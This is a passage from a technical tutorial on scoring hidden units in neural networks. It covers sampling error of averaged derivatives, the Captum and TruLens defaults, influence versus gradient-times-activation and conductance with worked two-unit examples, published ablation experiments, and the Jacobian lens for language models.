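When the inputs are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error indicates how far the sample average is likely to be from the population average. If d₁, …, dₙ are the derivatives for one unit and d̄ is their mean, then

s = √[((d₁ − d̄)² + … + (dₙ − d̄)²)/(n − 1)] and standard error = s/√n

So far, inputs A, B and C have been the entire distribution, so the averages are exact. Suppose instead that they are three random draws from a larger population. The derivatives for z₁ are 3, 1 and −1, with mean 1. The squared deviations are 4, 0 and 4, so s = √(8/2) = 2 and the standard error is 2/√3 = 1.15. This is larger than the score, so we can't tell from the sample whether z₁'s influence is positive or negative. For z₂ the derivatives are −1, −1 and −2, which give a mean of −1.33 with a standard error of 0.33.

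The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. If s stays at 2, reducing the error for z₁ to 0.1 takes 400 inputs.

The order of two units can be uncertain even when each score is fairly precise, so we test the order separately. Here z₂ outranks z₁ because 1.33 exceeds 1. On each input, we subtract z₁'s derivative from the size of z₂'s, which gives −2, 0 and 3. These differences have a mean of 0.33 and a standard error of 1.45, so the order could easily be different in another sample. We take the difference on each input because the same image may raise or lower both derivatives.

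Even if no unit in a layer of 4,096 had any influence, about 190 would score more than two standard errors from zero by chance, and these would be at the top of the ranking. Selecting the top units from a large layer therefore tends to exaggerate their scores. A simple precaution is to split the inputs in half, choose the units using one half and report their scores from the other.

The formula also assumes the inputs are independent. A hundred frames from one video or a hundred tokens from one document contain less information than a hundred unrelated examples, so the analyst should average within each video or document first and use those averages as the d's. If a few extreme derivatives dominate the sum, the standard error is unreliable, since another sample might contain more of them or none.

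Small groups need to be sampled deliberately because a random sample includes few of their members. In a random sample of 100 loan applicants, about 10 are self-employed. If s is 2 in each group, the standard error is 0.63 for the self-employed and 0.21 for the employees. Drawing 50 from each group makes both errors 0.28, and the analyst can still estimate the population average by giving the employees' average a weight of 0.9 and the self-employed average a weight of 0.1.

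For points on a line from a baseline, the error comes from approximating an integral with a finite number of points. It can be checked by doubling that number and seeing whether the scores change. The standard error does not apply here, because the points are not a random sample. A Gaussian cloud does have a sampling error, but it concerns only the neighbourhood of one image, so even 10,000 noisy copies of one cat image give no information about other cats.

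### What Captum and TruLens compute

By default, the InternalInfluence methods of Captum and TruLens do not give the average derivative over a class or dataset.

Captum places points along a line in the input space, 50 by default, and takes the derivatives at the hidden layer. It chooses the points and their weights by the Gauss–Legendre rule, which approximates the integral of a smooth function more accurately than evenly spaced points do. It does not multiply by the activation. Users can score either the values entering the layer or those leaving it. For a ReLU, these are the values before and after the cutoff.

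The method returns a separate set of scores for every input. Averaging these over a class gives an average over the lines from baseline to input, which can differ considerably from the average over the images themselves. In the two-unit network, suppose the hidden values rise in proportion along each line from an all-zero baseline. The line scores on A, B and C are then 3, 2 and 1 for z₁, and −0.5, −0.5 and −1 for z₂. They average 2 and −0.67, so z₁ ranks first, but the derivatives at the inputs themselves average 1 and −1.33, which puts z₂ first. Captum's method returns the plain derivatives if each input is passed as its own baseline with a single step, because the line then collapses to that input.

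Captum has a smoothing wrapper called NoiseTunnel that works with most of its methods. Kokhlikyan and colleagues list three variants: SmoothGrad, which averages the signed derivatives; SmoothGrad Square, which averages their squares; and VarGrad, which computes their variance.

Captum is actively maintained. Version 0.9.0 came out in April 2026, according to piwheels' *captum*, a listing of Python packages, and it requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, according to PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* show that version 0.8.0 added "influence functions", but despite their name, these score training examples, not hidden units. Version 0.7.0 added a wrapper for attribution over a full dataset, but the notes do not mention hidden layers, so anyone planning to use it on hidden units should check that it supports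 them.

TruLens lets the user choose the distribution. TruLens' *Distributions of Interest* describes a line from a baseline and a Gaussian cloud, each represented by a list of equally weighted points around one record. As in Captum, the user must average over records to get a score for a class. TruLens multiplies by the activation by default, but the user can turn this off by setting `multiply_activation` to false.

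The cloud in TruLens takes the variance of the noise, while Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level in terms of standard deviation. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 15% corresponds to a variance of 0.0225. Entering 0.15 instead would give a standard deviation of 0.39, more than twice the recommended amount.

Snowflake, a data company, has since acquired the TruEra platform, whose developers had released TruLens, and now presents the library as a tool for building applications on language models. As of version 1.0, TruLens (2024) installs packages for logging, feedback and a dashboard by default. The older documentation in TruLens' *NN Explainability* lists support for PyTorch from version 1.2 and TensorFlow from 1.14, both released in 2019, so compatibility with a current model is doubtful. For new work in PyTorch, implementing the six steps above directly takes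 little code and makes the defaults explicit.

### Whether a class average fits single images

A class average is most useful if it also identifies the units that matter on individual images of the class. Leino and colleagues tested this in the VGG16 experiment mentioned earlier. They ranked the units of the first fully connected layer separately for each image and by the average over its class. They then set the units to zero in each order and recorded how quickly the network's output for the predicted class fell. If the class average misses units that matter on a particular image, the output should fall more slowly under the class ranking than under the image's own.

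The two curves nearly coincided for the hidden units, with a gap the researchers describe as "very small". When they repeated the test with pixels ranked by integrated gradients, the class ranking did clearly worse than the separate rankings. They give no figure for either gap. The output also fell faster when they removed hidden units than when they removed pixels, which they take as evidence that the units correspond to concepts more specific to the class.

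That last comparison is weak. The horizontal axis is the percentage of features removed, but the layer has 4,096 units, while a 224 × 224 image with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 input values. Removing 1% therefore means removing 41 hidden units or about 1,500 input values, and neighbouring pixels largely duplicate one another. Removing a feature sets it to zero, which is a common value for a unit that follows a ReLU, but black dots scattered over a photograph produce an image unlike any in the training data.

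The difference between the two gaps is more convincing, because each gap compares two rankings of the same features, but it has several possible causes. One is that pixels change their meaning from image to image, as Leino and colleagues argue. Another is that integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel's own value, which varies between images, while the influence of a hidden unit doesn't include such a factor. A third is that only two layers of weights separate this hidden layer from the logits, so its derivatives have less opportunity to vary between images than those of an earlier layer. The paper also mentions no separate set of images for testing the class rankings.

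A less compute-intensive version of this check uses only the stored gradients and works at any layer. For each image, the analyst takes the 1% of units with the largest derivatives and counts how many are also in the top 1% of the class average. If the overlap is high for nearly all images, the class ranking is a reasonable summary of the individual rankings. If it is low for a recognisable subgroup, such as kittens or cats photographed at night, that subgroup needs its own average.

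## Influence or attribution: whether to multiply by the activation

A unit's influence describes how the output responds to a small change in the unit, whatever the unit's current value. A unit that is off on every cat image can therefore have a large influence on the "cat" score. Many analysts instead want to know how much each unit's actual value contributed to the score. They multiply the derivative by the unit's activation, or by the activation's change from a baseline, which turns the influence into an attribution.

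### Gradient times activation, integrated gradients and conductance

The simplest attribution is gradient times activation:

zⱼ × ∂g/∂zⱼ, with the derivative at z = h(x)

Multiplying the derivative by the activation zⱼ estimates how much the output would fall if we set the unit to zero, assuming the derivative stays constant as the activation goes to zero. To compare with a baseline input x′, whose hidden values are z′, we replace the factor zⱼ with zⱼ − z′ⱼ.

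Integrated gradients drops the assumption of a constant derivative. The earlier formula for inputs also works at a hidden layer if we treat the hidden values as the inputs of g:

(zⱼ − z′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ(z′ + t(z − z′)) dt

This draws a straight line in the hidden layer, which may pass through combinations of hidden values that no input produces. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan avoided this in *How Important Is a Neuron?* by keeping the straight line in the input and asking how much of its effect passes through each hidden unit. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to input i is a sum over the units of the layer, with one term ∂g/∂zⱼ × ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ for each unit. Keeping only the term for unit j gives the conductance of unit j for input i:

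(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ × ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ dt

where both derivatives are at the point x′ + t(x − x′). Plotted over the pixels of an image, these values show which pixels affect the output through the unit. Their sum over all inputs is the unit's total conductance. If we instead add up the conductances of all units in the layer for one input, we recover that input's integrated gradient. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so the total conductances of a layer also sum to the output's change from the baseline.

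### Conductance as a path through the hidden layer

Computed directly from its definition, conductance needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that this scaled poorly in TensorFlow, and they limited one of their experiments to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar and colleagues then showed that total conductance does not need those derivatives. The proof has three steps:

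1. On the line, input i has the value x′ᵢ + t(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate dxᵢ/dt at which it moves.
2. Substituting this and moving the sum over inputs inside the integral gives ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ × [the sum over i of ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dt] dt.
3. By the chain rule, the bracket is dzⱼ/dt, the rate at which the hidden unit itself moves.

Hence

**total conductance of unit j = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ × (dzⱼ/dt) dt**

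Conductance multiplies the derivative of g with respect to the unit by the unit's change at each step, and sums these products along the path that the hidden values trace as the input moves. The unit's influence on the same line is ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ dt, which differs only in omitting the factor dzⱼ/dt. Parts of the line where the unit's value is constant therefore add nothing to its conductance, and parts where its value falls contribute with the opposite sign to the derivative.

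To compute the integral, divide the line into n steps with points x⁽ᵏ⁾ = x′ + (k/n)(x − x′) and take

the sum over k = 1, …, n of ∂g/∂zⱼ at x⁽ᵏ⁾ × [zⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − zⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)]

Each step takes one forward and one partial backward pass for the whole layer. With a single step, the sum reduces to the derivative at the input times the unit's change from the baseline. When the baseline's hidden values are zero, this product is gradient times activation, which is therefore the crudest approximation of conductance.

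### The two-unit network at input B

On input B, the two-unit network has hidden values (1, 2) and output 3z₁ − z₁z₂ = 1. Let the baseline have hidden values (0, 0), which give an output of 0, and let the hidden values follow the straight path (t, 2t) from t = 0 to t = 1. The derivative with respect to z₁ is 3 − 2t, which averages 2, and z₁ changes by 1, so its conductance is 2. The derivative with respect to z₂ is −t, which averages −½, and z₂ changes by 2, so its conductance is −1. The two conductances sum to 1, which equals the change in output.

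Gradient times activation gives 1 × 1 = 1 for z₁ and 2 × (−1) = −2 for z₂, which sum to −1. The discrepancy comes from the product z₁z₂, which lowers the output by 2. Conductance attributes half of that reduction to each unit, while gradient times activation attributes all of it to each, because removing either unit alone would remove the whole product.

| Score | z₁ on B | z₂ on B | Sum on B | z₁, average over A, B and C | z₂, average over A, B and C |
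|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1.33 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.67 | −3.33 |
| Conductance | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2.33 | −1.67 |

When averaged over the three inputs, conductance ranks z₁ first, while the other two scores rank z₂ first. The average conductances sum to the average output, 0.67.

Completeness also helps in choosing the number of steps. With n steps, the computable sum gives 2 − 1/n for z₁ and −1 − 1/n for z₂, so the total is 1 − 2/n instead of 1. It is 0.2 too low with 10 steps and 0.02 too low with 100. An analyst can compare the total with the known change in the output and add steps until the gap is small enough.

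The attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is input A, with hidden values (1, 0) and output 3, then z₁ stays constant along the path to B, while z₂ rises by 2 at a constant derivative of −1. The conductances are now 0 and −2, which sum to the output's change from 3 to 1. z₁ therefore receives most of the attribution for the difference between B and a zero baseline, but none for the difference between B and A. Influence at B does not use a baseline, so it remains 1 and −1.

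### Which path to follow

Later researchers have used several versions of integrated gradients on hidden units, often without the factor that distinguishes conductance. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare these versions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They call conductance arguably the most principled and note that recent benchmarks omit it. Their IG-inputs version moves the input along a straight line, averages the output's derivative with respect to the unit, and then multiplies the average by the unit's total change. IG-activations moves the hidden values along a straight line instead.

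The versions agree in the example above because the hidden path is straight and the hidden values move at a constant rate. Suppose instead that the lower part of the network produces the hidden values (t, 2t²) as the input moves, with the same endpoints. The scores on input B then differ:

| Version | z₁ | z₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 2.33 | −1.33 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 2.33 | −1 | 1.33 |
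| IG-activations, moving the whole layer | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Moving one unit and holding the other at its value on B | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The derivative for z₂ is largest near the end of the path, where z₂ also changes fastest. IG-inputs does not capture this because it averages the derivative before multiplying, so its scores do not sum to the output's change.

The last row needs no integral because, when only one unit moves, the accumulated product of derivative and movement equals the effect of resetting that unit, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) gives a formula of this kind, in which a neuron's value rises from zero to its actual level in m steps. If the rest of the layer stays fixed, the m gradients only approximate what a single ablation run would give exactly. They are worthwhile if the whole layer is scaled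 together, because one series of passes then scores every neuron. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) traces this practice from conductance to the search for "knowledge neurons", which supposedly store particular facts, and then to neurons for biases, languages and cultures. It also notes that scoring every neuron with repeated passes takes a lot of compute in a model with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

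The 2019 conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?* gives a partial axiomatic argument for conductance. If the hidden values come from a bounded grid, any score that is linear in g, gives zero to units on which g never depends, and satisfies completeness must be a weighted combination of path integrals through the hidden layer. A further axiom, partition consistency, helps to choose the path. It applies when the inputs divide into groups and each group of hidden units depends on only one input group, and it requires each hidden group's total score to equal the total for its input group.

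This axiom rules out always integrating along a straight line in the hidden layer. Let the output be x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Integrated gradients then gives each input ½. Let the hidden units be y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, so the output is g = √y₁ × y₂. Each hidden unit depends on only one input, so it should also receive ½. But on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the hidden layer, y₁ receives ⅓ and y₂ receives ⅔. (The published proof gives ⅔ for y₁ because it drops a factor of ½ from the derivative, but its conclusion still holds.) Conductance follows the curve (t², t) and gives ½ to each. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that these axioms do not uniquely determine conductance, since partition consistency applies only to networks with this separated structure and a uniqueness proof would need another axiom.

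### The dispute over signs and completeness

The best-known objection to influence uses a network with one input and one hidden unit. The unit computes y = −x, and the output copies y, so an input of 1 gives an output of −1. The derivative of the output with respect to the unit is +1 everywhere, so the unit's influence is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this "highly undesirable" because the unit is the only one in its layer, yet its score has the opposite sign to the output. Conductance gives −1, because the unit falls by 1 as the input moves from the baseline of 0 to 1. Gradient times activation also gives −1 here.

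Leino and colleagues replied that the objection assumes completeness, which is required for dividing up an output but not for measuring sensitivity. An influence of +1 is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because raising the unit's value from −1 to −0.9 raises the output from −1 to −0.9.

They added that even measures of credit do not always satisfy completeness. Their example comes from power indices, which measure how much say each voter has in a collective decision. In a committee of three that decides by majority, each member's vote is decisive when the other two disagree. If the members vote by tossing coins, this happens half the time, so each scores ½ and the total is 1.5. The Shapley value gives each member ⅓, for a total of 1. According to Leino and colleagues, Philip Straffin proved that the choice between the two indices depends on how independently the voters act.

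The reply succeeds as a defence of the definition, because the two sides have adopted different axioms and neither refutes the other. No score can satisfy both. For a linear function αx, linear agreement requires a score of α, while completeness requires α times the change in x. But the reply defends less well the way people, including Leino and colleagues, use influence. They tested their rankings by setting units to zero and watching the output fall, which measures what the units' current values contribute. If a unit is already at zero, this test shows no effect, however large the unit's derivative is.

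Completeness is also less of a safeguard than the objection suggests, because scores can sum correctly and still have the wrong sign for a particular change. On input C, the two-unit network has hidden values (2, 4) and output −2. The conductances from a zero baseline are 2 and −4, which correctly sum to −2. Yet setting z₁ to zero would raise the output to 0, so z₁ lowers the output at this input even though its conductance is positive. The derivative with respect to z₁ is −1, which has the right sign. The conductance is positive because it includes the early part of the path, where z₂ was still small and raising z₁ raised the output.

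*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The scores from such a method may be no better than chance at predicting a model's response when an input changes locally. Conductance is complete and linear in the network's output, so its total guarantees nothing about the effect of changing one unit.

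Gradient times activation can also misstate a unit's contribution. Suppose the output is max(y − 1, 0) and the unit y rises from 0 to 1.1. The output is 0.1 and the derivative is 1, so gradient times activation assigns the unit 1.1, eleven times the output. Conductance gives 0.1, because the derivative is zero until y reaches 1. (*How Important Is a Neuron?* uses an input just below 1 for this example, but the derivative is zero there. The example works just above 1.) The opposite failure occurs when a unit saturates, because the local derivative vanishes even though the unit matters.

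### The 2018 experiments

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores on GoogLeNet, treating each of 5,484 convolutional filters in nine layers as one unit. For each of 100 ImageNet validation images, they took the ten filters that each method scored highest, switched them off one at a time, and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted class. The table shows the correlation between the scores and the drops, both for GoogLeNet and for a 256-filter model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

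| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, text |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Influence, averaged along a line | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Gradient times activation has the highest correlations, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test is biased towards it. Switching off one filter while everything else stays in place is a finite version of the derivative at that image. In the two-unit network on input B, setting z₁ to zero lowers the output by 1 and setting z₂ to zero raises it by 2, exactly as gradient times activation predicts. Conductance gives 2 and −1 and would look worse in such a test, even though, unlike gradient times activation, it accounts for the output as a whole.

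This bias does not explain the poor results for influence. They attribute the negative correlation on text mainly to the influence formula leaving out the word embeddings, whose entries are mostly negative. That can only be part of the explanation, because whether a negative entry raises or lowers the filter's value depends on the filter's weights.

A second test switched off several filters together. Switching off filters in order of conductance changed the prediction after 3.7 ablations on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Switching off the ten filters with the highest influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 images. This gap is too large to be due to chance, and it is to be expected given the scale problem, since filters from nine layers were ranked together without correcting for the size of their activations. Dhamdhere and colleagues report no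 figure for gradient times activation in this test, so the results cannot show whether using the path improves on simply multiplying by the activation. The main text of the 2019 version omits the ablation studies.

Both versions include a test of whether the scores identify units that characterise a class. It used four sets of five ImageNet labels: dog breeds, types of water vessel, and two random selections. For each label, the researchers scored the filters on about 30 images and held back about 20. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the five labels using only the filters with the highest total score for any label. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy over all four sets.

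| Score | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |
| Influence, averaged along a line | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |

The test set has about 400 images, so each figure has a standard error of around 2 points. With five filters, conductance scores far higher than influence (68.85 versus 48.50). With twenty, its lead over gradient times activation is small enough to be noise. On a further task from 2019, which sorted 566 questions by the type of answer they required, five filters chosen by conductance gave 86.58% accuracy, compared with 80.58% for influence and 73.16% for gradient times activation.

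This test feeds the filters' activations to a linear classifier, so it favors filters that are strongly active on one class. That gives an advantage to any score that includes the activation, whether or not the original network relies on the filter. But this advantage doesn't fully explain the results, because activation alone did worst.

The more serious limitation is that none of these experiments tested the average derivative over a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues use "internal influence" to mean the derivative averaged along a line from a baseline to each image. Leino and colleagues' definition allows this kind of average, but their own experiments on classes average over the images themselves. The two averages can rank units differently, as they do in the two-unit network. The 2018 results are therefore good evidence against ranking filters for one image by an uncorrected derivative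 averaged along a line, but weak evidence about class averages.

Leino and colleagues compared influence averaged over a class with average activation. In VGG16's first fully connected layer, they kept the units with the most positive and most negative influence on a class, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the reduced network still recognised the class. For pelicans, the reduced network found 95% of the images, against 79% when they chose units by average activation and 65% for the full network. For chainsaws, the figures were 71%, 21% and 14%. Influence did better in all five classes they tried, and none of the networks had false positives. They chose the number of units that gave the best result, which inflates the figures for both reduced networks. They did not test the product of derivative and activation, so the experiment shows only that the derivative contains information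 that the activation lacks.

In one test, Shrikumar and colleagues found that using the whole path made little difference to the error. They used a network that classifies handwritten digits, with an all-black image as the baseline. In each of two convolutional layers, they reset together the 10% of units whose activations differed most from the baseline, then compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores. The average error of conductance was 457.9 in the first layer and 255.5 in the second. Multiplying the derivative at the image by the unit's change in activation gave errors of 457.3 and 255.3, and took 14 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance with ten steps. DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from the baseline through the network by fixed rules, had an error 8% lower than conductance in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. Shrikumar and colleagues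 caution that multiplying the derivative by the change can fail badly in saturated networks, and advise against it in most cases.

### Later comparisons in language models

Conductance is still used. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), for example, applies the computable sum to neurons in models that judge how well a document answers a search query. Most recent comparisons, however, are about which factor to multiply by and how to obtain the derivative.

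The most direct test of multiplying comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each of a million prompts, they scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top five in each layer. They then grouped neurons that often appeared together. A group explained a prompt if, within some set of layers, removing the group changed the next-word prediction substantially and keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons did not. On 852,263 test prompts, the share explained by the first 10,000 groups depended strongly on the score:

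| Score, in absolute value | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 9.94% |
| Gradient × standardised activation | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Groups with neurons shuffled between them | 2.91% |

Multiplying by the activation raised the share by more than half, and activation alone did no better than the shuffled groups. The product had some advantage because Shilov and colleagues removed neurons by setting them to zero, and gradient times activation estimates the effect of doing that. The gradient alone does not account for how far each neuron was from zero. The scores also applied to single prompts, whereas a class average would have had to rank neurons without using their activation on a given prompt.

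It is less clear whether integration improves on a plain product. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports results from a benchmark that scores connections between attention heads and other large components of Llama 3.1. The error measures how much the selected part of the model differs in behaviour from the whole, averaged over different numbers of connections. Across five tasks, the derivative times the change from a contrasting prompt had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for IG-inputs, 0.16 for IG-activations and 0.74 for a random ranking. The extra passes of integration therefore gave no benefit on average, though conductance was not tested and the components are much larger than single neurons.

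RelP matched the best average of 0.08 with one backward pass. It freezes each nonlinearity at its current value, which leaves the computation linear except where two signals multiply each other. It halves the gradient through each such product, because gradient times activation would otherwise count the product twice. In the two-unit network, this gives 1 × (3 − 2/2) = 2 for z₁ and 2 × (−1/2) = −1 for z₂, the same scores as conductance on the straight path. On sentences that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The secretaries near the cars", about 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced the preference for "have" over "has" almost perfectly when the researchers set the other neurons to their mean values. Integrated gradients along the hidden line used ten backward passes and needed more neurons.

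*Matryoshka attribution* learns the scores instead of calculating them from a formula. At each training step, the method partly replaces the activations of low-scoring components with those from a contrasting prompt, then adjusts all the scores to preserve the original answer. It significantly outperformed every other method the researchers tested on the same benchmark, including integrated gradients and the derivative times the change. The first training step alone is equivalent to the derivative times the change, up to a constant shift, so the improvement comes from measuring and correcting the results of actual replacements. The method needs a separate training run for each behaviour, and its scores can't be simply interpreted as a rate or a share.

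### Matching the score to the question

The choice depends on the change the analyst has in mind.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| How would the output respond if this unit rose slightly on every input in the population? | Influence |
| What would happen on this input if we reset this unit and left the others alone? | Derivative × (activation − reset value) |
| How did the units together take the output from its baseline value to its present one? | Conductance |

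Influence is suited to steering a model by adding a small, fixed amount to a unit, as Guo and colleagues did with language-model features. Ranking units by influence alone is a poor way to decide which to delete, and gradient times activation takes hardly more computation.

The factor that multiplies the derivative should match the value to which the analyst plans to reset the unit. If the analyst will set units to their mean instead of zero, the factor should be the activation minus its mean. Averaging the signed result over the whole population can then give zero even when the output depends strongly on the unit. For example, if the output contains the term 5z, the derivative is always 5, but z minus its mean averages to zero, so the attribution does too. Averaging the absolute values avoids this.

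The multiplication also has to come before the averaging. The average of derivative times activation equals the influence times the mean activation, plus the covariance of the derivative and the activation. This covariance is positive if the derivative tends to be higher when the unit is more active, and negative if it tends to be lower. For z₁ in the two-unit network, the influence is 1 and the mean activation is 1.33, but the average product is only 0.67, because the derivative is lowest on input C, where z₁ is most active. Computing attributions later therefore requires each input's gradient and hidden values, not just the averaged gradients.

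## Average derivatives in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate hidden vector for each token at every layer. Anyone who averages derivatives in such a model must therefore choose a layer and the token positions at which to change the unit and read the output. Researchers first used these averages to trace how information about one grammatical fact moves through a model, and later to find a direction in the hidden state for every token in a model's vocabulary.

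### Splitting an influence along paths

To choose correctly between "is" and "are" after "The farmer that the parents love", a model must retain the information that "farmer" is singular and ignore the plural "parents". In 2020, Kaiji Lu and others studied how this information reaches the output of an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They used the chain rule to split a word's influence among the paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of the derivatives along its steps, and the sum over all paths is the derivative of the output with respect to the input.

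In the two-unit network, suppose a single input feature x sets z₁ = x and z₂ = 2x, so that x = 1 produces input B. On that input, the path through z₁ contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the derivative with respect to x, and the path through z₂ contributes −1 × 2 = −2. The derivative is their sum, −1, which does not show that the two contributions partly cancel.

Ranking every path is feasible in a small network but not in BERT, where the number of paths multiplies with each layer. Lu and colleagues therefore scored patterns, which are lists of nodes that a path must pass through in order. Between two listed nodes, the path may take any route. The derivative of one listed node with respect to the previous one adds up all those routes, so a pattern's influence is the average of the product of these derivatives. As described earlier, the quantity they differentiate is the difference between the two verbs'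 logits, and they average along a line from the mask token's embedding. Their search starts with only the input word and the output, then adds the most influential node in each layer. It can miss the strongest path because it never revisits a choice.

They applied this to a six-layer BERT, with 1,000 sentences for each grammatical construction, and to a larger BERT that classified film reviews. Skip connections, which copy a token's vector from one layer to the next, made up 75.4% of the nodes on the paths they found. In the sentences about farmers, the subject's number passed along skip connections until one attention head in the last layer moved it to the verb's position. Part of this share comes from the architecture, since copying leaves derivatives almost unchanged regardless of the sentence. The result is still a good reason not to treat attention weights as a map of information flow.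 In ablation tests, the patterns accounted for the flow 74% more accurately on average than attention-based methods, and 25% more accurately than methods that score each layer separately.

### From one relation to a whole vocabulary

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) looked for a linear map that turns a language model's representation of a subject into its representation of a related object. For the relation "plays the instrument", for example, the map should turn the representation of "Miles Davis" into that of "trumpet". According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they obtained each map by averaging the whole Jacobian of the object's representation with respect to the subject's over a handful of examples. Each relation therefore has its own distribution of interest, which consists of the prompts that express it.

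To build the Jacobian lens, the subject of the same paper, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic widened the distribution to ordinary text and related the hidden state to the model's output vocabulary. They name the work of Hernandez and colleagues as a forerunner, along with two older readouts, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The lens has the same form as the measure Leino and colleagues defined in 2018, but this is not evidence that one came from the other.

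### The averaged Jacobian

Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and let h(final, t′) be the residual stream at the last layer and position t′. Both are vectors of d numbers. The Jacobian of the second with respect to the first is a d × d matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes when entry j of the earlier state changes. The lens for layer ℓ is the average of these matrices:

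**J = the average, over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t, of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)**

The condition t′ ≥ t is there because these models process text from left to right, so a change at one token cannot affect earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used to train the model. Each sequence contains 8,256 pairs of positions that meet this condition.

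Their pseudocode sums over the later positions, whereas this formula averages over them. If every pair of positions counts equally and all prompts have 128 tokens, the summed matrix is 64.5 times the averaged one. This factor doesn't affect the readout, which normalises the result, but anyone interpreting the entries as rates has to divide by it. Averaging over t′ for each t, and then over t, would give a different matrix, in which late positions count for more.

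An average of several matrices need not resemble any of them. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows this for four open models by comparing singular values, and offers a theory of which directions remain after averaging.

### Why each row is a set of influences

The model's unembedding matrix W turns the final state into scores for the next token. It has one row of d weights per token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the sum of its weights times the entries of the final state, which the model first normalises to a standard length. Multiplying W by J gives one vector per token, called the token's lens vector. The entry for token w and residual-stream unit j is

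the sum over i of W(w, i) × [the average of ∂h(final, t′)ᵢ/∂h(ℓ, t)ⱼ]

The weights are the same for every prompt and position, so we can move them and the sum inside the average:

the average of ∂[the sum over i of W(w, i) × h(final, t′)ᵢ]/∂h(ℓ, t)ⱼ

The expression in square brackets is the score that token w would get without normalisation. The entry is therefore the influence of unit j in the sense of the first section, with the cut at layer ℓ. The quantity of interest is the token's score before normalisation at the same or a later position, and the distribution of interest is over random prompts and pairs of positions.

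The quantity has to be the score before normalisation because normalisation divides by the length of the final state, which varies between inputs. That division would multiply each derivative by a different factor before the averaging, much as the softmax does. Normalisation usually also multiplies each entry by a weight, called the gain. The gain is the same for every input, so it can be included in W without affecting the argument. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses lens vectors to pass information between models, includes the gain in W.

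A token's score is a raw logit, so it has the ambiguity described earlier. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes neither the model's predictions nor the order of the tokens in the readout. But it adds a common vector to all the lens vectors, which changes the effect of pushing the hidden state along any one of them. Subtracting the mean lens vector from each one removes the ambiguity.

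The two-unit network is a small example. Let its final state be (3z₁, z₁z₂) and let the weights for "cat" be 1 and −1, so that the "cat" score is 3z₁ − z₁z₂ as before. The Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (z₂, z₁), which average to (3, 0) and (2, 4/3) over inputs A, B and C. Weighting these averaged rows by 1 and −1 and adding them gives (1, −4/3), the influences of z₁ and z₂ from the first section.

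### What the readout computes

To see which words a hidden state h is disposed to produce, Gurnee and colleagues compute

softmax(W × norm(Jh))

and list the tokens with the highest values. This amounts to replacing all the layers after ℓ with one matrix. Apart from the normalisation, the score of token w is the sum over units of the unit's influence on w times the unit's present activation. The lens vectors are influences, but the readout is closer to an attribution.

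The readout also differs from gradient times activation, which takes both factors from the same input. Here the activation comes from the text under study and the derivative from a thousand other texts. The table compares the two sums with the true "cat" score in the small network:

| Input | True "cat" score | Lens score | Sum of gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −1.67 | −1 |
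| C | −2 | −3.33 | −10 |

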